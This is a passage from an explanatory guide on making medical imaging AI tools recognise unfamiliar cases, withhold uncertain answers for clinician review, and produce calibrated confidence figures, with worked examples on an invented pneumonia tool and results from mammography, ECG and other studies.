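| Patient has both lungs | A question to the doctor | No result |

Rules like these are easy to implement, and a doctor can understand why one has blocked a result. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *CURE-OOD* that predictions of cancer survival became notably worse when the scanner settings differed from those in the training data, which supports the rule on settings.

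A rule can fail when data are missing. If the software treats a blank age as a pass, it will accept any child whose age isn't recorded. But in the Hanoi files that Chapagai and colleagues used, most ages are missing, and a strict rule that rejected blanks would have withheld 84% of the results, although all the patients were adults. A hospital with records like these has to repair them before it starts using the tool.

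Rules also catch only what somebody foresaw and recorded. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, give the example of ink marks on photographs of skin, which do not appear in the patient's record or the file header. The software has to examine the image to find them.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. One method is to train several networks separately and issue a warning when they disagree, as the invented tool's four networks did over the patient with one lung. Another is to train a second network to redraw the training images. It will probably redraw an unfamiliar image badly, so the tool issues a warning when the difference between the original and the copy (the reconstruction error) is large.

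A third approach measures how far the image lies from the training data inside the model. A neural network reduces each image to a list of numbers, called features, from which its last layer computes the scores. The developers run the training images through the network and record their features. For each diagnosis c they calculate the average features, μ_c. They also calculate a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. For a new image with features h, the Mahalanobis distance is:

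D = the smallest value, over all diagnoses c, of √[(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)]

The software issues a warning when D exceeds a cut-off, for example the value that 95% of in-scope test images stay below.

The formula is easier to follow with one diagnosis and two features, a and b. If the developers rescale both to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is r, then:

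D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²)

Suppose that in the invented tool a rises with the height of the right lung and b with the height of the left, and that r is 0.9 because the two heights are usually similar. A very tall man has a = 2 and b = 2, which gives D = 2.1. A patient without a left lung has a = 2 and b = −2, which gives D = 8.9. About one adult in twenty is that far from the average on either measurement alone, but the patient's combination is extremely rare. With a cut-off of 2.4, the tool warns only about the patient with one lung. Real networks have hundreds of features or more, and few of them have such a clear meaning.

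The method discounts differences along directions in which the training images already vary a lot. This is why the tall man passes, but a strange image that differs along one of those directions will pass too.

### High confidence on unfamiliar images

It would be simpler to skip all this and rely on the model's class probability, on the assumption that an unfamiliar image will produce a low one. That assumption is wrong, and the formula shows why. If the invented tool computes a score z₁ for pneumonia and z₂ for no pneumonia, then:

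P(pneumonia) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 8 and 5 give 95%, and so do scores of 2 and −1, although the second image may contain much less of anything the model learned to recognise. The two probabilities must also add up to 100%, so the model cannot assign any probability to "neither of these".

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a network to name the surgical instrument in video frames of gallbladder operations. When it predicted "grasper" on familiar frames, its average probability was 79%. On frames of robotic instruments operating on pigs' kidneys, that average rose to 94%. A rule that withheld low-probability answers would have withheld more of the answers on familiar frames than on unfamiliar ones.

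Radiology models that write reports can fail in the same way. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the developers gave their model a synthetic X-ray containing an apple-shaped object. The model confidently labelled it a prosthesis, the closest thing it had learned.

### What the detectors miss

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets. The underlying models identified dividing cells in tumour slides, surgical instruments in video, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The table gives average results for moderately unfamiliar images, such as slides of another type of tumour or scans of brains damaged by a stroke. Here the AUC measures how well a detector ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones.

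| Detector | AUC | Unfamiliar images missed when 95% of familiar ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers of the network | 0.96 | 12% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one late layer | 0.79 | 51% |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 0.72 | 63% |
| Highest class probability | 0.53 | 92% |

A detector that guessed at random would miss 95%, so class probability was almost useless. The best result is also less reassuring than it looks, because Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the detectors on other images from the same unfamiliar datasets, whereas a hospital doesn't know in advance what will turn up. They warn that the best detector's score is potentially misleading because it mostly reflects changes in equipment and staining. That detector separated unfamiliar slides from familiar ones almost perfectly when the species, scanner and laboratory all differed from the training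 data, but did much worse when only the cell type differed. It also performed poorly on light smoke in the surgical videos. In the invented tool, a detector like this might flag a harmless change of X-ray machine and miss a rare lung disease imaged on the usual one.

Anthony and colleagues also tested 40 detectors, mostly on photographs of skin, and found that most detected red ink, which resembles a skin lesion, better than black ink. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. Missing inked photographs matters because the classifier's accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points on those with black ink and 20 on those with purple ink.

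The researchers tested the explanation on chest X-rays with a model that identifies enlarged hearts. Hearts appear bright on X-rays, and the detector was better at finding small bright squares added to the images than dark ones. When the researchers retrained the model on images with darkened hearts, the detector became better at finding dark squares. Part of the cause seems to be the weakness in the distance formula, since differences in colour lay along directions in which the training images already varied.

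The distance method can still be a good choice. When the unfamiliar object was a colour chart beside the skin, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97, compared with about 0.60 for an ensemble and 0.56 for class probability. One detector based on reconstruction error performed just as well when the colour changed, but its AUC on the charts was only about 0.75. Developers might do better to run two different detectors than to look for a single best one.

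Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss the model's errors on familiar ones. Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, looked for such errors by altering chest X-rays and measuring how much the model's output changed. The model's detection rate was 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the X-rays with the most unstable outputs, although its confidence was high. Chapagai and colleagues also tested agreement between a model's outputs on altered copies of an image as a warning sign. It did about as well as confidence for one model at Stanford, but confidence did better in the other five combinations of model and hospital.

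### The curve of error against share answered

If a case passes every scope check but the tool's confidence is low, the tool can withhold its answer and pass the case to a clinician. The idea is old: *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) cites work by Chow from 1970. To see what withholding achieves, developers sort their test cases by confidence, keep the most confident ones and calculate the error rate among those. They repeat this for every possible share of cases, a procedure that *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) sets out for cervical smears. The result is a curve of two quantities:

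share answered = cases answered ÷ all cases

error among answered = wrong answers given ÷ cases answered

Researchers call the share answered "coverage", which has nothing to do with the coverage of an anchor. Suppose the invented tool reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 100 wrong:

| Withheld | Answered | Wrong answers given | Error among answered | Tool's error rate on withheld cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
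| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | – |
| 100 | 900 | 65 | 7.2% | 35% |
| 200 | 800 | 40 | 5% | 30% |
| 400 | 600 | 21 | 3.5% | 20% |

Withholding answers for the 200 least certain cases avoids 60 errors and cuts the tool's error rate from 10% to 5%. Withholding answers for the next 200 avoids only 19 more.

Doctors still have to diagnose the 200 X-rays on which the tool withholds an answer, so the fall from 10% to 5% doesn't mean that patients receive half as many wrong diagnoses. If doctors get 15% of those wrong, they make 30 errors, and the total falls from 100 to 70. If they get 35% wrong, they make 70 errors, and the total rises to 110. Withholding reduces the total only if the doctors' error rate on these cases is below 30%. Their average error rate on all X-rays is a poor guide, because an X-ray that is too faint for the tool may be too faint for them as well. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to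 Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) likewise notes that experts who correct an AI's outlines may disagree with each other, and that a hurried correction may be wrong.

The benefit of withholding answers varies widely. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of brain tumours on MRI, withholding answers for the least certain 5% of scans raised accuracy from about 96% on all scans to 98% on the rest. Per 1,000 scans, 50 go to a clinician, including roughly 18 of the 37 that the model got wrong. Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray network in Hanoi was a much harder case, because 42% of the more confident half of its positive findings were still false.

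Papers often reduce the curve to the area under it, where lower is better. The area was about 0.01 for the brain scans and 0.42 for the findings in Hanoi. Much of that gap reflects how many errors each model made before any answers were withheld, so the area is a poor measure of whether confidence picked out the right cases. A hospital needs the point on the curve where it intends to operate. It may also want what *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) calls generalised risk, the share of all patients who receive a wrong answer. For the invented tool, that share falls from 10% to 4%.

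The developers should choose the cut-off using one set of patients, fix it, and report results on another. Even then, a guarantee about the error rate holds only if future patients resemble the test patients, and patients at a new hospital may not. The system therefore has to check scope before it applies the cut-off.

### Handing uncertain mammograms to radiologists

Breast screening suits this approach because most mammograms are normal and many programmes have two radiologists read each one. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated the approach with past exams from Germany. Exams with scores below a lower cut-off counted as confidently normal, and those above an upper cut-off as confidently suspicious. The radiologist's original decision stood for all exams in between.

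At two sites that had supplied no training data, the software alone caught 84.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of the healthy women. The average radiologist did better, with 87.2% and 93.4%. Combining the two gave the best results, 89.8% and 94.3%, because the software outperformed radiologists on the exams where it was confident. At this setting, the software correctly cleared 63% of exams without a radiologist. When the researchers moved the lower cut-off so that the software cleared 74%, the share of cancers caught by the combination fell to 88.3%.

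The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident output. It also counted only cancers that screening had found, so it could not reveal any that both radiologists had missed. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the study.

Automating too much of the reading can cause cancers to be missed. In *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, researchers applied an AI score from 1 to 10 to 122,969 past Norwegian exams. Treating scores of 1 to 5 as normal would have halved the reading workload and lowered the detection rate only from 0.61% to 0.60%. Treating scores of 1 to 9 as normal would have lowered the rate to 0.53%, with roughly 100 fewer cancers found.

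These rules depend on the software's score and do not account for whether the radiologist would do better. CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) presented as a test in "a hypothetical medical setting" using stored data, was meant to address this. It learned when to rely on the AI and when to defer to the clinician from the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis in each past case. On British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading at the same rate of missed cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15%, but with only three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

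Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women in routine care at 12 German sites that used a later version of Vara's software. The software tagged exams as "normal" when it was confident that they were. If a radiologist judged an exam unsuspicious but the software was confident that it was suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. It showed nothing for all other exams.

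Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The study was not randomised, and radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison depends on statistical adjustment. Some of the extra detections were very early cancers that might never have caused harm.

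A Dutch study, again only a simulation, went further and had the software decide some exams alone. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that Verboom and colleagues used 41,469 past exams, choosing their cut-offs on half of the women and testing them on the other half. They measured the software's uncertainty by the entropy of its score for the most suspicious region. Uncertainty was low enough for the software to decide 38% of exams, and two radiologists read the rest. The cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading, and the recall rate hardly changed. The software's AUC was 0.96 on the exams with low uncertainty and 0.87 on the others.

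The software gave two women with invasive cancer scores too low for recall, but its uncertainty was high (0.86 and 0.98), so radiologists would have read their exams. A 52-year-old woman with a very early cancer also scored too low, but with an uncertainty of 0.57, which counted as certain. Hers was the only cancer found by screening that the combined method would have missed because of the AI. Verboom told AJMC (2025), a US healthcare publication, that the figures may not apply in other countries, since in the United States a single radiologist usually reads each exam.

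### What withholding costs

False warnings outnumber true ones when out-of-scope patients are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients who reach the invented tool's detector are out of scope, and the cut-off passes 95% of the rest. The detector issues 49 false warnings. At the lowest miss rate in Gutbrod and colleagues' tests, it also issues about 18 true ones, so roughly one warning in four is right. With the single-layer Mahalanobis detector, one in six is right. Doctors may learn to dismiss the warnings. Hekler and Buettner list alert fatigue among the barriers facing a widely used American system for predicting sepsis. A cut-off that passes 99% of in-scope patients would reduce the false warnings to about ten, but it would miss more out-of-scope patients.

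Withholding also affects some groups more than others. In the Dutch study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to receive an uncertain score. If the invented tool withheld 20% of its answers overall but 50% for patients with lung fibrosis, those patients would wait for a radiologist more often while others got an immediate result. Withholding may still be safer. In Leibig and colleagues' simulation, the software alone caught fewer cancers than radiologists in several subgroups, but no subgroup had a significant loss once uncertain exams went to a radiologist. Developers should report both the share withheld and the error rate for each group, because a tool can have a low error rate for a group and still rarely give that group an answer. Relaxing the cut-off for one group would let more errors through, so collecting more training data from that group is a better remedy.

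The last danger is that a doctor takes the absence of a result to mean "normal". In the German study, the software had no confident result for about 39% of the exams in the AI group. Radiologists spent a median of 30 seconds on these exams and 16 seconds on those tagged normal, so they did not treat the two alike. But they had been trained on the software and were going to read every exam anyway, which may not be true of a tired doctor in an emergency department.

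Even an explicit "normal" tag may make readers less careful. Radiologists using the software found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams tagged normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, where the software computed the tag but did not show it, radiologists found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. These raw figures are based on few cancers, and the groups differed in other ways, so they are only a hint.

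A blank space on the invented tool's screen could mean that the tool found no pneumonia, withheld its answer or never ran. The developers can remove the ambiguity by always showing a message with the reason, such as "No result: patient is under 18" or "No result: confidence too low. This does not mean the X-ray is normal."

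## Producing a confidence figure that matches how often the system is right

A message such as "confidence too low" is reliable only if the confidence figure behind it is. The hypothetical pneumonia tool calculates its figure from the difference between two scores. That calculation does not ensure that the figure matches the share of patients with that figure who have pneumonia, even though it looks like a probability.

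A model's confidence figure can be far from how often it is right. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, ran a publicly released model on the heart tracings of 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital. The model gives a probability for each of 11 heart conditions. Its average probability for a narrowed aortic valve was 40%, but only 5% of the patients had the condition. The model still ranked patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.78. The probabilities were similarly inflated for test patients from the hospital that had supplied the training data, so the move to Boston did not cause the inflation.

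Large neural networks often have a different fault, overconfidence, which comes from how developers train them. Training reduces a penalty, −log(probability given to the right answer), summed over the training cases. Once a network classifies nearly all of these cases correctly, it can still lower the penalty by raising the probabilities it gives the right answers, for example from 95% to 99.9%. It then makes more mistakes on new cases than it did in training, but remains just as confident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a small network of an older design with a 110-layer one on everyday photographs. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The large one was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

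A system is calibrated if:

P(output is right, given that confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

Of the outputs the system gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Developers can't check this at every exact confidence value, because few patients will get an output at precisely 80.3%, so they group outputs by confidence.

### Measuring the gap

The table adds stated confidence figures to the earlier example of withholding answers, in which the invented tool made 100 errors on 1,000 X-rays. For simplicity, all X-rays in a group have the same figure.

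| X-rays (invented tool) | Stated confidence | Outputs that were right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 65 (65%) | 13 points |
| 100 | 88% | 75 (75%) | 13 points |
| 200 | 96% | 181 (90.5%) | 5.5 points |
| 600 | 99.5% | 579 (96.5%) | 3 points |

A reliability diagram plots stated confidence (the second column) along the bottom and the share of cases the tool got right (the third column) up the side. For a calibrated tool the points lie on the diagonal. Here they all lie below it, so the tool is overconfident. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many cases each point represents, so developers should add the counts and an interval for each point. With 65 right out of 100, the 95% interval runs from 55% to 74%. The stated confidence of 78% is above that range, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

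The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |share right − average confidence|

For the invented tool, the average gap is 0.1 × 13 + 0.1 × 13 + 0.2 × 5.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.5 points. This average hides the 13-point gap in the least certain cases, where a doctor most needs an accurate figure. It also depends on how the developers draw the groups, since errors in opposite directions within a group cancel out. Suppose the tool gives 100 outputs at 80% confidence, half of them "pneumonia" and half "no pneumonia". If 30 of the first 50 and all of the second 50 are right, the group looks perfectly calibrated, although a "pneumonia" output at 80% is right only 60% of the time. Developers should check the two outputs separately.

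A tool that gave 90% confidence to every output would have an ECE of zero on these X-rays, because it is right 90% of the time. It would also be useless for deciding which outputs to doubt. The Brier score penalises this:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong

A lower score is better. The tool in the table scores 0.083, and the tool that always states 90% scores 0.090. Only about 0.005 of the 0.083 comes from the gaps in the last column. Adjusting the confidence figures can't remove the rest, because every group contains both right and wrong outputs that the tool can't distinguish.

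The AUC doesn't measure calibration. If the developers halved every probability of pneumonia, the ranking of patients and therefore the AUC would stay the same. Gray, Page and colleagues, in *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed papers on 130 deployed tools and found that 96 used this kind of measure. Only a minority used any other measure besides counts of right and wrong classifications. Yet 68 of the tools gave users a bare probability, which is safe to act on only if somebody has checked its calibration.

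### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair leaves the network alone and divides its scores by a constant T, called the temperature. With z₁ as the score for pneumonia and z₂ as the score for no pneumonia:

P(pneumonia) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂)/T)

A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0% or 100%. The developers choose T using a calibration set of patients with known diagnoses whose data they did not use to train the network. They pick the value that gives the smallest average penalty on this set, calculated with the same formula as in training. Fitting only one number leaves little room for overfitting, so this step seldom repeats the fault it is meant to correct.

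For the invented tool, the best T is about 1.6. The four confidence levels fall from 78%, 88%, 96% and 99.5% to 69%, 78%, 88% and 96%. The average confidence falls from 95.5% to 90%, which matches the tool's accuracy, and the ECE drops from 5.5 points to 1.2. The Brier score improves only from 0.083 to 0.079, since the tool is no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. (These are results on the X-rays used to choose T, so the developers would have to confirm them on others.)

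Guo and colleagues found that the method worked well on photographs. For the 110-layer network, it cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method, which replaces T with a matrix, raised the ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the calibration set.

One advantage of temperature scaling is that it never changes which diagnosis ranks first. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it is the only linear rescaling of the scores with this property. The same property prevents it from moving a probability across 50%, so it would be the wrong fix for a model that gives a 60% probability of valve disease to many patients with a healthy aortic valve. Platt scaling, which multiplies the score by one constant and adds another, can shift all the probabilities down.

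A small calibration set can also make calibration worse. If the network makes no errors on it, the penalty keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the method sets every confidence to 100%. Mattei and Loureiro suggest not letting T fall below 1, so that the method cannot make a network more confident than it was.

Developers also have to revise any cut-off that uses the old figures. Suppose the invented tool withholds answers below 90% confidence. That rule withheld 200 of the 1,000 answers before the repair and withholds 400 afterwards, because the group that was at 96% is now at 88%.

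### Ensembles and random dropout

Temperature scaling doesn't help a network detect patients unlike those in its training data. An ensemble, such as the invented tool's four networks, may detect them, because networks trained from different random starting points often give different predictions for such patients.

But disagreement between the networks can't reveal a mistake that they all learned. If every collapsed lung segment in the training data were labeled as pneumonia, all four networks would agree on the wrong answer. The averaged probability isn't automatically calibrated either, so the developers still need to check it and perhaps adjust it with temperature scaling.

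Monte Carlo dropout imitates a group of separately trained networks but requires training only one. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends. If they leave it on and run the same X-ray through the network 30 times, they get 30 slightly different answers, and the spread of those answers is used as a measure of uncertainty. But the answers all come from variations of one network, and their spread depends partly on what share of units the developers chose to switch off.

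Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*. Their software outlines infected tissue on MRI scans using five networks, each of which processed a scan 30 times. To measure uncertainty, the software computed the entropy of the predictions for every pixel. On 50 patients from two hospitals that had supplied no training data, the correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.74. A cut-off chosen at the first hospital caught 84% of the unreliable outlines.

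These results are good, but a measure of doubt that ranks cases well is not a probability of error. The results also come from a selected set of patients. The researchers excluded 90 of the original 300, mainly because of metal artefacts, mismatched files or very small lesions, and a warning would matter most on difficult scans like these. They say that nobody should apply their cut-off to another type of scan, scanner or network without recalibrating it.

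The extra computation may not help. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reports that, in recent comparisons, more elaborate methods did not consistently beat the confidence of a single network. A sensible developer would compare an ensemble with one temperature-scaled network on the same patients before choosing the ensemble.

### How 70% becomes 22%

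Even a perfectly calibrated figure depends on how common the disease is. Suppose the invented tool is calibrated in emergency departments where 30% of X-rayed patients have pneumonia. Another department X-rays almost everyone with a cough, and only 5% of them have pneumonia. The tool gives one of these patients a 70% probability of pneumonia.

Bayes' rule gives the corrected figure. It is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it:

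new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new site ÷ odds of disease at the old site)

The old probability of 70% gives odds of 0.70 ÷ 0.30 = 2.33. The baseline odds of disease are 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053 at the new site and 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43 at the old one. The new odds are therefore 2.33 × 0.053 ÷ 0.43 = 0.29, or a probability of 22%.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Suppose that 1,000 patients at the old site include 300 with pneumonia and 700 without, and that 100 of the 1,000 have X-rays that score 70%. Of those 100, 70 have pneumonia and 30 do not, so about 23% of patients with pneumonia and 4% of the others have such an X-ray. At the new site, 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. At the same rates, about 12 of those 50 and 41 of the other 950 will have an X-ray that scores 70%. About 22% of the patients with that score will therefore have pneumonia (calculated before rounding).

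The calculation assumes that 23% of patients with pneumonia and 4% of those without it have this kind of X-ray at both sites. The assumption fails if the second department sees pneumonia earlier, when the patches are fainter, if more of its patients without pneumonia have scarred lungs, or if a different X-ray machine changes the scores.

Otabor and colleagues tested a correction of this kind on the heart model. They assumed its raw figures reflected a population in which half of patients had each condition, then adjusted them to the actual rates in the model's training data. The developers had published those rates, so the correction required no diagnoses from Boston. For the narrowed aortic valve, the difference between the average probability and the true rate fell from 35 percentage points to less than one.

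The simple correction worked less well for predicting a weak right ventricle, one of the heart's pumping chambers. The corrected probabilities still averaged about 11%, whereas 5.8% of patients had the condition. Platt scaling on local diagnoses removed that error. The researchers compared the two methods using the Brier skill score, which is 0 for a model that does no better than giving every patient the overall rate of the disease and 1 for a perfect model. The score for the right ventricle was 0.04 after the simple correction and 0.14 after Platt scaling. A hospital with no local diagnoses can start with the simple correction, but it can't know how well the correction has worked until it collects some.

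### Conformal prediction

Instead of correcting the probability, developers can have the system return a prediction set, which is a list of possible diagnoses built to contain the true one in a chosen share of cases. The usual method is conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets out the steps. Suppose a hypothetical extended version of the pneumonia tool gives probabilities for pneumonia, heart failure, a collapsed lung segment and a normal X-ray, and the developers will accept a set that misses the true diagnosis in 10% of cases.

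1. They take 99 patients with known diagnoses whom the network has not seen in training.
2. For each patient, they compute a score s = 1 − (probability that the tool gave to the true diagnosis). A high score means that the tool was badly wrong.
3. They sort the scores and take the one at position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, counting from the smallest. This is the cut-off, q. (If the position is not a whole number, they round it up.)
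4. For a new patient, the tool lists every diagnosis for which 1 − probability is no greater than q.

If q is 0.85, the tool lists every diagnosis it gives a probability of at least 15%. For a patient with probabilities of 60% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure, 10% for a collapsed segment and 5% for a normal X-ray, it lists "pneumonia or heart failure". For a patient with 92% for pneumonia, it lists only "pneumonia".

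The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. The developers can't compute the score of the new patient's true diagnosis, but if the patient comes from the same population, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the other 99. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it is no greater than q and the set contains the true diagnosis.

The guarantee holds however poor the network's probabilities are, but if they were random, the sets would have to be long to meet it. Short sets are therefore a sign of a good model only if they also contain the true diagnosis as often as guaranteed.

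The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as patients. With a single set of 99 patients, chance may make the cut-off a little too strict or too loose. The formula that Angelopoulos and Bates give puts the true rate between about 85% and 94% for nine out of ten such sets. They recommend about 1,000 calibration patients for most purposes, which typically keeps the true rate between 88% and 92%.

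### Why the guarantee is not for each patient

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Foygel Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that a method can be right for 95% of all patients and still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as it is right more than 95% of the time for older ones. A doctor who reads "90% guaranteed" will probably assume that the figure applies to the patient in front of her, and she could be badly wrong.

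The reason is that the rank argument assumes the new patient is a random draw from everyone who comes to the hospital. Once the doctor knows that her patient is 23, he is no longer a random draw from that group, and his score may tend to be higher than the others'.

No method can remove this problem entirely. The calibration set contains no exact copies of the patient, so without some assumption about how much similar patients have in common, nobody can rule out that he is an exception. Foygel Barber and colleagues cite proofs that, for continuous measurements such as blood pressure, a guarantee for every individual would require ranges of infinite average length.

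The researchers also examined a weaker guarantee, that the method is right for at least 95% of patients in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. A simple but wasteful way to meet it is to use a method that is wrong for only 0.5% of all patients. Even if all those errors fall within one such subgroup, its error rate is at most 5%. The researchers proved that, without further assumptions, no method can do much better than this. A hospital would therefore have to accept the very wide ranges of a 99.5% guarantee to get a 95% guarantee for all its larger subgroups.

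Developers can choose a few groups in advance and compute a separate cut-off for each. The guarantee then holds within each group, but every group needs its own calibration patients. With ten calibration patients who have lung fibrosis, the cut-off is the tenth smallest score, so it depends entirely on the tool's worst case. With eight, the cut-off would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the tool has to list every diagnosis.

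In practice, prediction sets can meet their target overall but miss it in subgroups. Mehrtens and colleagues found this when they applied conformal prediction to photographs of seven skin conditions. The sets contained the true diagnosis too often for ordinary moles and not often enough for the other six conditions, including melanoma. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports that, in hospital records from Boston, standard sets reached their 90% target overall but not in several clinically important subgroups. It proposes a way to reduce the shortfall when developers don't know in advance which groups matter.

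Sets add little to a tool that answers only yes or no. The invented tool's possible sets would be "pneumonia", "no pneumonia" and "either", and returning "either" amounts to withholding an answer. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a tool could meet a 90% target by returning "either" for 90% of patients and a wrong answer for the other 10%. They also warn against treating one-item sets as especially reliable. The 90% applies to sets of all sizes together, so one-item sets may be right less often than that.

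### Checking and repairing calibration at a new hospital

All of these repairs rely on data from patients in a particular place. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which accuracy and calibration got worse when the data changed. Medical studies from 2026 suggest that a system's ranking of patients usually degrades less at a new hospital than its probabilities do.

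- *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) tested a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist radioactive iodine. On patients from elsewhere, its AUC was about 0.90, but only 61 patients had the outcome for every 100 that the model predicted.
- *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms* (2026) reports an ECE of 12 points on familiar data and 21 points on data from another source.
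- *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model for Postoperative In-Hospital Mortality Risk* (2026) trained a model of deaths after surgery on each of two databases and tested it on the other. The AUCs were 0.91 and 0.88, but the probabilities did not match the death rates, even on patients from the model's own database.

The surgical model also shows how the ECE can mislead. On one of the databases, its ECE was only 5 points. Yet according to its published calibration figures, patients with a predicted 50% risk of dying had an actual risk of about 2%. The ECE was probably low because few patients had high predicted risks, so the worst errors hardly affected the average.

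Before doctors rely on a tool, a hospital can run it with the results hidden from them and compare those results with the final diagnoses. Suppose the tool reads 400 local X-rays and its probabilities of pneumonia add up to 120. The hospital should then expect about 120 cases, but it finds 72. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of √(sum of p(1 − p)), which is at most about 9 cases here, so a shortfall of 48 means that the probabilities are too high.

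The next check is whether they are also too spread out. The hospital fits this line to the local patients:

log-odds of disease = a + b × log-odds of the stated probability

Here log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A calibrated tool has a = 0 and b = 1. Mattei and Loureiro trace this kind of test to the statistician David Cox in 1958. Medical researchers still use it and call b the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means that the tool's high probabilities are too high and its low ones too low. The thyroid cancer model had a slope of 0.30. If a were zero, a predicted probability of 90% would correspond to an actual probability of 66%, and a prediction of 10% to an actual 34%.

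The hospital can also use the fitted line to correct each stated probability, which is Platt scaling on local data. With few local cases, it is safer to fix b at 1 and estimate only a, which shifts all the figures up or down together. The hospital should test the corrected figures on patients it did not use for the fit. For conformal prediction, the hospital repeats the original calibration steps on local patients. When Mehrtens and colleagues applied a cancer detector to tissue slides from other clinics, its prediction sets missed their target coverage, and recalibrating on 1,000 of the new images restored it.

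Recalibration can't add information that the tool lacks. The heart model was poor at detecting thickened heart walls, with an AUC of 0.68. After local Platt scaling, its probabilities matched observed rates on average, but its Brier skill score was only 0.07. Most patients got a figure close to the overall rate, so a doctor would learn little from it that she couldn't find in a textbook.

Without a local check, prediction sets can look precise but often be wrong. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models of chronic kidney disease whose prediction sets were meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time. The sets did so 97% of the time on familiar data, but only 22% to 25% of the time on another hospital's patients. Two of the models gave nearly every patient a one-item set, so about three-quarters of those confident answers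 were wrong. The study recommends tracking how often the sets contain the true answer as an immediate signal that a model is outside its valid domain. This signal is easy to understand, but it isn't immediate, because the hospital has to wait for the true diagnoses.

### Losing calibration over time

A tool that passes the check in January may fail it in July. If the share of the invented tool's X-rays that show pneumonia falls from 30% in winter to 15% in summer, a 70% confidence figure that was correct in winter should be 49% in summer, by the same calculation as before. New scanners, new software versions and changes in which patients doctors send for an X-ray can have similar effects. The hospital should compare expected and observed cases again at regular intervals and after every known change.

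Using the tool can distort the comparison. Once doctors see its results, they may order CT scans mainly for patients the tool flags. The hospital then learns the true diagnosis of the flagged patients but not of those the tool missed. To keep the comparison fair, the hospital needs to follow up a random sample of all patients, including the unflagged ones.

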